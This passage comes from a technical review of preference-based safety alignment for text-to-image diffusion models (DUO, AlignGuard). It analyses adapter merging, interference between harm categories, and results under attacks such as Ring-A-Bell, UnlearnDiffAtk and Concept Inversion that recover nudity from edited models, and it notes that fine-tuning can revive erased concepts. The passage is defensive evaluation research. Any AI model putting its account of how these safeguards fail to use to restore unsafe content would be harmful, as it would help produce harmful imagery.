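2. Load the adapters one at a time, run all the prompts through each, and record the absolute value of every neuron's activation.
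3. For each prompt and each neuron, add one to the count of the adapter with the largest value.
4. For each neuron, copy the weights from the adapter with the highest count.

Take two adapters, for violence and nudity, with three neurons each. On one prompt, the violence adapter's activations are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, and the nudity adapter's are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4. Signs don't matter, so violence gets a point for neuron 1 and nudity gets a point for neurons 2 and 3. After 100 prompts the counts might be:

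| Neuron | Violence adapter strongest | Nudity adapter strongest | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 17 | Violence |
| 2 | 35 | 65 | Nudity |
| 3 | 52 | 48 | Violence |

The merged adapter is the same size as either original. Merging doesn't add the adapters' changes together, so it avoids the accumulated drift that could affect DUO's four violence adapters. But it discards all of the nudity adapter's weights for neuron 3, even though violence won only 52 prompts to nudity's 48. The result would be the same if violence had won its prompts narrowly and nudity had won its prompts by a wide margin. With seven adapters, 15 prompts out of 100 can be enough to win a neuron.

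A large activation also isn't necessarily useful. The count doesn't measure whether an adapter wins on prompts from its own category, so an adapter could end up with most of the neurons just because its weights are large.

The number of prompts hardly matters. IP was 0.08 with 10 prompts, barely more than one per category, and 0.07 with 100. CLIPScore was higher with 10 (33.35 against 32.32), so 10 prompts seem at least as good a choice as 100.

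### Other ways to merge

Liu and colleagues compared Co-Merge with four general-purpose merging methods, none of which uses data. Model Soups averages the weights. Git Re-Basin reorders neurons to match across models before combining the models. Task Vectors adds up the changes from each model. TIES drops small changes, resolves conflicts in sign, and averages the remaining changes.

| Merging method | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
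|---|---|---|---|
| Git Re-Basin | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task Vectors | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Model Soups | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| TIES | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Co-Merge consistently outperforms the other merging methods on safety, but Model Soups and Git Re-Basin both do better on FID and CLIPScore, so the paper's claim that Co-Merge consistently outperforms them is only partly right. Task Vectors destroyed the generator, as one might expect, since it adds seven adapters that each already move the model far enough.

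Model Soups, an alternative to Co-Merge, averages the seven adapters, which shrinks anything only one of them learned to a seventh of its size. It still cut IP from 0.51 to 0.14 with almost no loss of quality. Multiplying the average by two or three might bring its results close to Co-Merge's, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Does the split match the harms?

Liu and colleagues tested every adapter on every category. For each category, the table lists the IP for the category's own adapter, the best adapter from another category, a single adapter trained on all the data, and the merged adapter.

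| Test category | Unedited model | Own adapter | Best other adapter | Single adapter, all data | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.17 (three tied) | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 (illegal activity) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.19 (hate, illegal activity) | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 (hate) | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Sexual content | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.11 (hate) | 0.16 | 0.07 |
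| Shocking content | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.16 (harassment) | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Illegal activity | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.11 (hate) | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The paper reports an average of 0.16 for the single adapter, but the adapter's seven category scores average about 0.20. Unequal category sizes can't explain the gap, because 0.16 is the lowest of the seven scores. An average of 0.16 would beat every category adapter except the one for hate, which averages 0.14, but at 0.20 the single adapter falls behind five of the seven.

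So an adapter trained only on the hate pairs did better than one trained on all the pairs. That supports splitting, though perhaps not for the reason Liu and colleagues give. If specialization explained the result, each adapter should outperform the others on its own category, but only the hate and violence adapters do. The self-harm adapter is tied for last on self-harm.

Training on one category of harm also helps with the others, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared content. Violence and self-harm both involve blood, and the hate data may contain sexual slurs, which would explain why the hate adapter removed sexual content better than the sexual-content adapter did. Another possible reason is that the safe captions in CoProV2 are very positive. All seven adapters may have learned the same general push toward cheerful pictures, which Q16 would rate as safer in every category. Testing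 the adapters on gloomy but harmless prompts would help separate the two explanations.

The merged adapter beats each specialist by a wide margin on the specialist's own category (0.07 against 0.16 for sexual content), although it keeps only some of that specialist's neurons. Keeping each adapter's knowledge intact couldn't produce this improvement. Co-Merge picks the largest activations from seven candidates, so the merged adapter probably changes the model more strongly than any of its sources, and some of its advantage may come from that strength alone.

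The experiments with rank are consistent with this. Doubling the rank from 4 to 8 cut the merged adapter's IP from 0.07 to 0.03 but raised FID from 70.96 to 73.42. Rank 16 did not improve safety further, and FID rose to 77.67. An IP of 0.03 is below the 0.06 for ordinary COCO captions, so the COCO figure isn't a strict floor. A fairer baseline for the merged adapter would be a single adapter with a higher rank or seven times the training.

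### Can suppressing one harm make another worse?

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that it can, at least for methods that steer the generator while it produces an image. The study varied the list of unsafe words that Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) pushes each prediction away from. It used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark for video generators. NudeNet classified the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16 classified those from the violent prompts.

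| Words SLD steers away from | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from hate made sexual prompts slightly more likely to yield nudity. Steering away from every kind of harm at once left 48.8% of the images from sexual prompts harmful (last row), compared with 3.2% when steering away from sexual content alone.

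Both effects follow if the categories' directions partly oppose each other. Suppose the prediction moves along $(1,0)$ toward sexual content and along $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ toward hate. Steering away from hate means moving along $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, which also moves the image 0.6 units toward sexual content. If the combined list behaves like an average of the two directions, it points along $(0.2,\,0.4)$, and the push away from sexual content drops from 1 to 0.2. Xiang and colleagues measured the real directions during generation and found that some opposed each other and that the pattern changed from one generation step to the next.

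The evidence is stronger for the dilution than for the outright increase. The dilution also appeared with SAFREE, which removes harmful components from the prompt's embedding (63.0% for the full list against 32.6% for sexual content alone), and on Stable Diffusion 3 (18.2% against 7.8%). The outright increase was 5.2 points with SLD and 5.4 with SAFREE, but only 0.2 with a longer, more specific word list, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly. With 500 prompts, a difference of 5 points could be partly due to chance.

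None of these experiments involves trained adapters, and AlignGuard's results show no comparable increase. No category adapter scores above 0.26 on any category, far below the unedited model's lowest score of 0.44. Dilution may well occur, since averaging the adapters with Model Soups left twice as much unsafe content as Co-Merge did. IP could also miss one harm replacing another, because if training replaced a bloody image with a naked one, the detectors would flag both and the score wouldn't change.

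Xiang and colleagues' remedy, CASG, steers away from one category at a time. At every denoising step, it compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction of each category and uses only the closest match. On T2VSafetyBench, this lowered SLD's rate of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8%. On I2P, the relative drop was 61% for sexual content but only 1% for harassment, so dilution seems to affect some categories much more than others. With seven categories, CASG takes about 10 seconds per image instead of 4.

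Co-Merge also picks a winner instead of averaging, but it picks once per neuron, and that choice applies to every prompt. A developer could instead keep the seven adapters separate and choose one for each prompt. That looks unpromising because, in the cross-category results, the adapter whose label matches the prompt is often not the best one. Classifying the prompt first wasn't reliable for SLD either. When GPT-4o chose the category, harmful images fell to 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench but rose from 15.7% to 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion.

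Treating related harms together may sometimes help. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces another winner-take-all method and reports that it stays effective when one model erases all seven I2P harms. The paper suggests that joint erasure can catch content that single-concept erasure misses, such as self-harm within a violent scene. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, however, lists conflicts between categories as a problem for future work.

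### Results on three generators

Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They measured IP on CoProV2's test prompts and on two prompt sets not used in training, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. They measured utility on 3,000 COCO captions.

| Generator | Method | CoProV2 | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
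| SD 1.5 | SLD | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| SD 1.5 | ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| SD 1.5 | UCE | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| SD 1.5 | AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| SD 2.1 | None | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 70.45 | 34.99 |
| SD 2.1 | AlignGuard | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 71.99 | 34.13 |
| SDXL | None | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 68.90 | 35.60 |
| SDXL | AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 75.20 | 34.67 |

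AlignGuard cut IP by between 66% and 86% across the three generators and three sets of prompts, but its lead over the other methods depends on the prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its IP is lower than the next-best method's by 0.15 on CoProV2, 0.08 on I2P and 0.05 on Unsafe Diffusion. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are fairer comparisons because AlignGuard was trained on captions from the same source as the CoProV2 test set.

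The concepts seem to matter less than the style of the prompts. On 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that CoProV2 doesn't contain, IP fell from 0.41 to 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.06 on SDXL, about as low as on concepts in the dataset. If a language model also wrote these prompts, that would explain why AlignGuard worked better on them than on the human-written ones.

### Seven names against 723 concepts

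Liu and colleagues first gave SLD, ESD-u and UCE the full list of 723 concepts to remove. According to the paper's main text, all three collapsed, but the figures in the supplement show that only two did.

| Method, 723 concepts | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
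| UCE | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 245.36 | 3.06 |

UCE's IP of 0.02 is lower than AlignGuard's, but its CLIPScore of 3.06 means that its images had nothing to do with the prompts. Its score of 0.25 on I2P is equally uninformative, because the detectors classify ruined images almost arbitrarily.

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues therefore set the three methods to remove only the seven category names. This was reasonable in that it let every method produce a working generator, and the collapse is good evidence that AlignGuard can handle a much longer list. But the comparison is uneven, because the three methods were given seven words while AlignGuard was trained on 15,690 image pairs with detailed captions. Some of the words are also poor targets, since "hate" and "shocking" don't describe anything visually specific.

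A list of 20 or 50 concrete terms, such as "blood" and "nudity", would have been a stronger test. UCE removed 100 artists' styles without serious damage in its developers' own experiments. The benchmark shows that AlignGuard does better than these methods as Liu and colleagues configured them. But AlignGuard also had far more information about what to remove, so the benchmark doesn't establish that the preference loss is the reason.

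### Have other researchers confirmed the results?

Users can download the aligned versions of all three generators from Visualignment, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Xiang and colleagues used the same two detectors to test the released model for Stable Diffusion 1.5, under its earlier name, SafetyDPO.

| Prompts | Liu and colleagues | Reduction | Xiang and colleagues | Reduction |
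|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2 | 0.51 to 0.07 | 86% | 28.2% to 4.2% | 85% |
| I2P | 0.36 to 0.11 | 69% | 42.2% to 13.7% | 68% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 0.52 to 0.16 | 69% | 52.3% to 16.7% | 68% |
| T2VSafetyBench | – | – | 58.3% to 24.0% | 59% |

The absolute rates for CoProV2 differ widely, even for the unedited model, perhaps because of detector settings or because Xiang and colleagues sampled only 1,000 prompts. But the relative reductions are almost identical. On T2VSafetyBench, which Liu and colleagues hadn't used, the reduction was smaller but still substantial.

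AlignGuard's ranking against SLD was less consistent between the two studies. Liu and colleagues ran SLD at medium strength with seven category names. Xiang and colleagues ran it at maximum strength with its original list of 20 words. With those settings, SLD left slightly fewer harmful images than AlignGuard on I2P (12.7% against 13.7%) and Unsafe Diffusion (15.7% against 16.7%). AlignGuard still did better on CoProV2 and slightly better on T2VSafetyBench. It also had a higher CLIPScore on ordinary captions (30.61 against 29.22), and unlike SLD, it is built into the model's weights.

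*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026), a paper on rewriting unsafe prompts, also lists IP scores for AlignGuard on the three generators. All nine match the original paper's scores to two decimal places. A fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so they were probably copied and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Xiang and colleagues' test confirms that the released model behaves as described, but it doesn't show that another group could train an equally good one. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* came closest to trying this when it retrained AlignGuard on different pairs as a baseline, and it got a much smaller improvement.

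## Do these objectives remove visual features that prompt-based erasers miss?

The argument for training on pictures is that a prompt-based eraser only breaks the link between a word and a visual feature, while DUO and AlignGuard remove the feature itself. If so, the edited model should stay safe when a prompt uses wording absent from training. It should still draw harmless things that resemble the unsafe ones, and an attacker who has the weights shouldn't be able to restore the feature. The evidence is fairly good on unfamiliar wording, mixed on harmless look-alikes, and limited on attackers with the weights.

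### Prompts unlike those in training

DUO leaves the cross-attention layers untrained and changes layers that process the partially generated image. Those layers should receive much the same input for a naked body, whatever words led to it. Attack prompts test this because they lead the original model to unsafe images without using the obvious words.

In Park and colleagues' main result, DUO reached a defense success rate of nearly 90% on nudity against Ring-A-Bell, an attack that needs only prompts, while keeping its images about as close to the original model's as SPM did. When they repeated the training with four random seeds, DUO's trade-off curve barely changed, and it stayed ahead of the other methods each time.

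DUO still beat the other methods on violence, though it blocked fewer attacks than it did on nudity and had to change the model more for each gain in safety.

UnlearnDiffAtk is a stronger attack that needs the model's weights. Park and colleagues tested it only on nudity and describe DUO as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method they tested was better at both defense and preservation. The comparison is with older erasers, and a good share of the attacks can still succeed against a Pareto-optimal method.

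Other groups got less consistent results. DUO's removal accuracy was 56.2% in the KSCU experiments, well short of 90%. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports DUO defense rates from 2% to 89% on few-step generators, depending mostly on $\beta$.

Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard with four attacks. All four give the generator only text, though P4D needs the generator's weights to find that text. The table gives the IP under each attack, with the scores on plain CoProV2 prompts in the first row for comparison.

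| Prompts | No alignment | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CoProV2 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| MMA | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard's IP ranges from 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 for ESD-u and 0.43 to 0.67 for the original model. The low end of AlignGuard's range is close to the 0.06 for ordinary COCO captions.

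The first row makes the other results less impressive, however, because MMA and P4D produced fewer unsafe images from the original model than the plain prompts did. They were therefore weak attacks in this setup. ESD-u also held up under three of the four attacks, scoring within 0.01 of its result on plain prompts. Most of AlignGuard's lead over ESD-u was already present on plain prompts.

Ring-A-Bell is the exception, nearly doubling ESD-u's IP from 0.22 to 0.43 and raising AlignGuard's from 0.07 to 0.12. The relative increases are fairly similar (95% and 71%), but AlignGuard's IP started much lower and stayed low. This is the best evidence in the table that AlignGuard's training carries over to disguised wording.

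The attack prompts all started from CoProV2's test prompts, which come from the same source as AlignGuard's training captions. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the P4D prompts were tuned against the aligned model or the original. If they were tuned against the original, the test measures how well AlignGuard handles odd phrasing, and an attacker who adapts to AlignGuard might succeed more often.

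The safety of both methods therefore extends to wording that wasn't in their training. AlignGuard's drop in IP from 0.41 to 0.06 on concepts outside its dataset also supports this.

### Harmless things that look similar

Removing a feature is only useful if the model keeps the harmless features around it. Park and colleagues tested this with harmless subjects that look like the unsafe content. After removing nudity, they had each model draw a man and a woman. After removing violence, which includes blood, they had it draw ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam. They measured the LPIPS between the edited and original models' pictures, averaged over 128 images. A lower LPIPS means a smaller change.

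| Removed | Subject | ESD | UCE | SPM | DUO, black-box setting | DUO, white-box setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Woman | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Nudity | Man | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Violence | Ketchup | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Violence | Tomato sauce | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Violence | Strawberry jam | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

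For nudity, the black-box setting is $\beta=500$ and the white-box setting is $\beta=250$. For violence, the two models have $\beta=1000$ and $\beta=500$, and the $\beta=500$ model is presumably the one that changed more.

Park and colleagues conclude that DUO effectively preserves the ability to draw similar but safe things, compared with existing methods. In the black-box setting, DUO changed every subject less than ESD and UCE did, but SPM, a prompt-based eraser, changed four of the five subjects less than DUO did. With 128 images, the standard error of each average is about 0.01, so the differences between SPM and DUO for the man and the woman could easily be chance, and the difference for ketchup is borderline. The differences for tomato sauce and strawberry jam, 0.07 each, are too large to attribute to chance.

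SPM's advantage probably comes from its adapter, which acts more weakly the further a prompt is from the concept's name. "Strawberry jam" is far from "violence", so the adapter hardly acts at all, whereas DUO's change applies to every picture. SPM's dependence on the prompt is likely to be a weakness under attack, though, because a disguised prompt that avoids the concept's name also weakens the adapter.

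The numbers for the woman are harder to interpret. LPIPS registers any change, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 can produce nudity from prompts that don't ask for it. If the original model sometimes drew the woman partly undressed and the edited one dressed her, the score would go up even though the edit worked as intended. That could also explain why SPM, UCE and DUO all changed women more than men. Counting how many of the original 128 pictures contained nudity would show how much of the change was intended.

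It probably can't explain all of it. At the white-box setting, DUO's score for the woman rises to 0.55, almost as high as ESD's. Liu and colleagues measured an average LPIPS of 0.71 between pairs of separate outputs from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so 0.55 is roughly three-quarters of the average difference between two separate outputs. So a developer who wants protection against attackers who have the weights, which is the relevant case for a public release, has to accept that the model will draw women quite differently than before.

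The table fits Park and colleagues' caveat that removing unsafe content may also degrade concepts with very similar features. Lower values of $\beta$ give a stronger defense but also cause larger changes to harmless subjects close to the target.

AlignGuard has no comparable test. For example, Liu and colleagues don't measure whether the aligned model still draws kitchen knives as it used to. Their scores on COCO captions don't show this either way, since most everyday photographs look nothing like violence or self-harm. Only the harmful part seems to change in their example pictures, but there are too few pictures to show how often that happens.

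### Is the feature gone, or only suppressed?

A model that never draws a naked body may have lost the ability or learned not to use it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) applies four kinds of probe to edited models and argues that some erasers rely on "destruction-based removal", which takes away the ability, while others rely on "guidance-based avoidance", which steers generation away from the concept.

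DUO and AlignGuard might seem to belong with avoidance because they train LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights in place and add a small correction. But a small correction can delete a feature completely. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where the second input signals bare skin and the second output passes that signal on. Here are two possible corrections to the layer's matrix, both of rank one:

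$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first input represents something that accompanies bare skin in all the training pictures, such as a studio backdrop. Every unsafe training picture then gives the input $(1,1)$. The original layer turns this into $(3,2)$, and both corrected layers turn it into $(3,0)$, so the two corrected layers have the same loss on these pictures. Bare skin without the backdrop gives the input $(0,1)$. The first corrected layer outputs $(0,0)$, because it removes the feature for every input. The second outputs $(0,2)$, the same as the original layer.

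An attack is in effect a search for inputs like $(0,1)$. Varied training pictures make the second kind of solution less likely because they break up the accidental associations it depends on. DUO's nudity pictures all come from the single prompt "naked", so some caution is warranted.

A model can withstand attack prompts almost perfectly and still contain the harmful concept, so the four attacks that Liu and colleagues present as a check on AlignGuard can't settle whether it removes such concepts from the model's capabilities. The evidence comes from two 2026 papers on other erasers. *UnHype* (2026) introduces an eraser in which a second network, guided by CLIP, produces the LoRA adapter. *BARRIER* (2026) introduces another eraser and compares it with AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which their developers optimized directly against attacks. Both papers report the same scores for the unedited Stable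 Diffusion 1.4, so their numbers are probably comparable. The table shows how often each attack recovered nudity.

| Method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell (prompts only) | UnlearnDiffAtk (needs weights) | Concept Inversion (needs weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.7% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 35.8% | 43.2% | – |
| UnHype | – | 1.1% | 0.0% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 66.3% |
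| STEREO | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| BARRIER | 3.2% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 13.7% |

AdvUnlearn blocked every Ring-A-Bell prompt and nearly all UnlearnDiffAtk attempts, but Concept Inversion still recovered nudity about two-thirds of the time. Its defense covered the attack routes it was trained against but left the visual knowledge largely intact. BARRIER is much weaker than AdvUnlearn against the first two attacks and much stronger against Concept Inversion. A low score on one attack is therefore weak evidence of a low score on another, even when both attacks require access to the model's weights. AlignGuard was tested only against attacks that work through prompt text, so its results don't show whether it also leaves visual knowledge largely intact.

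Park and colleagues ran Concept Inversion on DUO and got completely corrupted images instead of nudity. They take this as a sign that the model's internal features are gone. The result at least shows that an attack that can recover nudity from prompt-based erasers failed to recover a recognizable naked body from DUO. This is useful to someone in charge of a public release, whatever the reason for the failure.

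But the corruption has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the attack may have been badly tuned. Park and colleagues used the same attack settings for every model, and settings that work on one model can fail on another. A better-tuned attack might still succeed.

The other possibility is that DUO damaged the model's ability to finish an unsafe picture without removing its knowledge of what belongs in one. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2026) studies the related problem of making a diffusion model forget individual training images. Park and Park, neither of whom worked on DUO, report that methods that raise the loss on unwanted images, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, often make the output noisier without fully forgetting those images.

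Their explanation concerns noise levels. On a schedule of 1,000 steps, a picture's coarse content forms above roughly step 750, its specific content between 750 and 250, and its fine detail below 250. In an experiment on a small artificial dataset, unlearning only at the lowest noise levels did not improve forgetting and made the remaining samples worse. They also found unwanted fine-grained noise in images the model was supposed to forget, while the images it was supposed to keep were unaffected.

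DUO picks its noise levels at random. If it draws them evenly, about a quarter of its updates fall in the range where the model fills in only fine detail. In that range, the loss can fall just because the model gets worse at rendering the last details of an unsafe image. An attacker who steers such a model toward nudity would get a garbled image, but the model might still encode the overall shape of a naked body. The safe image in each pair should limit this effect by protecting the textures both images share. Park and Park didn't test paired training, so the effect may be weaker in DUO.

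Two fairly simple checks would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could use the same attack to recover a harmless concept, such as a bicycle, from the DUO model. If the bicycle comes out clean and nudity comes out corrupted, the attack works and the damage is specific to nudity. A more direct check would be to measure DUO's noise-prediction error on new unsafe pictures at each noise level. The error should rise at the middle and high levels if the model has lost the concept, but mainly at the low levels if its rendering is damaged.

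The other way to look for hidden knowledge is to train the model further. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that concepts removed by existing erasers return when someone later fine-tunes the model, even on unrelated data. In the paper's example, a model that had unlearned Van Gogh's style produces it again after such training. Unrelated pictures can't teach a model to paint like Van Gogh, so it must still have had the knowledge in some form.

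The paper adds that developers of safety and unlearning methods seldom test whether fine-tuning on harmless pictures brings unsafe content back. There seems to be no published test of this on a DUO or AlignGuard model. The experiment would be quick, since training DUO takes about ten minutes, and it matters because people routinely fine-tune public generators to add a style or a character. Merging the adapter into the weights, as Liu and colleagues recommend, makes the alignment hard to reverse without retraining, but many users do retrain, most of them with no intention of undoing the alignment.

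The two-output example suggests why revival might be easy even after a real deletion. The feature is gone from the first corrected layer, but the earlier layers still compute the bare-skin signal and the later layers can still use it. Only one number has to move away from zero for the feature to come back. Harmless training data is more likely to move that number if it has more in common with the deleted feature, and ordinary portraits could have quite a lot in common with nudity.

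*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* proposes a defense that restricts later fine-tuning to changes that are unlikely to restore the erased concept. It works on models that have already been through unlearning, so a developer could in principle combine it with DUO or AlignGuard. Because the person doing the fine-tuning has to apply the defense, it can prevent a cooperative user from restoring the content by accident but can't stop a hostile user, who would leave it out.

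*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reviews recent work that uses training-free probes, such as In-Painting Probing and Partial Diffusion Completion, and reports that many erasers retain traces of the concept. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tests seven erasers, none of which uses preference training. Nobody seems to have published results from either set of tests for DUO or AlignGuard. DUO's corrupted pictures can plausibly be read as evidence of removal in the strict sense, but that explanation is untested for AlignGuard.

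### Does the preference loss deserve the credit?

Even where DUO and AlignGuard clearly do better than prompt-based erasers, the comparisons don't isolate the reason. DUO uses a preference loss, learns from 256 pairs of pictures, and trains only layers outside cross-attention. UCE does none of these things, since it computes new cross-attention matrices directly from words. ESD-u is more similar because it also leaves cross-attention unchanged, but its training signal comes from the word "nudity" instead of image pairs.

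Each of these other differences could matter a good deal. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) still erased concepts through text, but used a varied set of prompts instead of a single keyword. Its models were significantly more robust than keyword-based ones under three attacks, including Ring-A-Bell. So a method can gain robustness without a preference loss by covering a concept more broadly.

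The way a method is trained can matter just as much. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) took four existing unlearning methods and retrained each with a different way of choosing the noise used in training, leaving its objective unchanged. The attack success rates on nudity fell in every case:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, standard | Ring-A-Bell, new sampling | UnlearnDiffAtk, standard | UnlearnDiffAtk, new sampling |
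|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| RECELER | 1.4% | 0.4% | 19.1% | 11.9% |
| ESD | 45.7% | 35.6% | 76.4% | 23.3% |
| EAP | 53.1% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 15.6% |

ESD's failure rate under UnlearnDiffAtk dropped from 76% to 23% even though the loss and the target word stayed the same. A similar gap between two differently named methods may therefore not come from a better objective.

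ESD's score also varies between papers. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against standard ESD 76.4% of the time in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* and 43.2% in *UnHype*, so a new method could appear far better than ESD or only somewhat better, depending on who ran the baseline. ESD, UCE and SPM are also old baselines, all from 2023, and the strongest erasers in the table of attacks on nudity do much better than ESD. Park and colleagues' 90% can't be compared directly with those figures because the prompts and detector settings differ, but it doesn't look exceptional by 2026 standards.

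Training without prompts can't explain AlignGuard's robustness, because its loss includes a prompt in every term and penalizes the model for ignoring the text. Image-based unlearning is usually said to be robust because it doesn't depend on the prompt, and Park and colleagues write DUO's loss without one.

The breadth of AlignGuard's data is a better candidate. It trains on thousands of captions about 723 concepts, and similar variety helped in *A Concept is More Than a Word*. The AlignGuard paper's results for ESD-u show how much the choice of targets matters even when the loss stays the same. A ready-made version that removes only nudity has an IP of 0.48 on CoProV2, barely better than no alignment. With the seven category names as targets, ESD-u scores 0.22. With all 723 concepts it scores 0.10, but its image quality is much worse.

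Liu and colleagues also made the opposite comparison, keeping the preference loss fixed and changing the images. With a black frame as the preferred image, AlignGuard's IP was 0.21, about the same as ESD-u's 0.22 with seven words. With matched safe images, it was 0.07. The preference loss alone evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage over a prompt-based eraser, and the training images account for a large part of the result.

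All the ablations in the AlignGuard paper keep the preference loss, so none of them shows what happens without it. The most informative control would be ordinary training toward the same safe images. For AlignGuard, this means keeping the seven adapters, the merging and the captions, and replacing both preference losses with plain noise-prediction errors on the safe picture:

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x^+_t,t,p^-)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x^+_t,t,p^+)\rVert_2^2$$

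The model would learn to generate the safe image for an unsafe prompt, but it would not be trained to avoid the unsafe one. If this version withstood attacks as well as AlignGuard does, AlignGuard's robustness would be due to its data rather than its preference objective.

DUO needs a few more runs because it differs from its baselines in more ways. Each run should use the same trainable layers, adapter size and output-preserving term.

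| Control for DUO | Pictures | Loss | What a gap from DUO would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe images only | Safe | Noise-prediction error | The push away from the unsafe image |
| Plain difference | Both | Safe error minus unsafe error | The way the preference loss fades as training succeeds |
| Word as target | None | ESD's loss | Learning from pictures instead of a name |

Park and colleagues have partly tested the plain difference, since their loss approaches it as $\beta$ goes to zero, and it degraded the images somewhat. The fading therefore probably helps preserve image quality, but it is unclear whether it also makes the removal more thorough.

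Training on safe images alone is a serious competitor to preference optimization. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat plain Diffusion-DPO at matching people's taste in images. For unlearning, it would probably do reasonably well against ordinary unsafe prompts but worse against attackers who have the model's weights, because it never directly raises the model's error on unsafe images. The case for preference training depends on this prediction being correct.

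The comparison would have to test each method at a range of settings. Ordinary training has no $\beta$, so a developer would vary the learning rate or the number of steps, then plot defense against preservation, as Park and colleagues did for DUO. With only one run of each method, the one that changed the model more would probably look safer, whichever loss it used.

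## What do the objectives cost on ordinary prompts?

A preference loss compares only pairs of safe and unsafe images, but it changes weights that the model uses to generate every image. DUO's output-preserving term and AlignGuard's second loss limit the side effects. At most settings, both methods stay fairly close to the original generator on FID and CLIPScore, although these metrics can fail to detect substantial damage.

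### How the damage spreads

Fu and colleagues used gradients to work out when training makes the preferred image worse, and the same calculation works for a picture outside the training data. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the error on the safe and unsafe images, and let $g$ be the gradient for some unrelated picture, such as a cyclist on a road. One small update of size $\eta$ changes the error on the cyclist by approximately

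$$-\eta\,g\cdot(a-b)=\eta\,(g\cdot b-g\cdot a).$$

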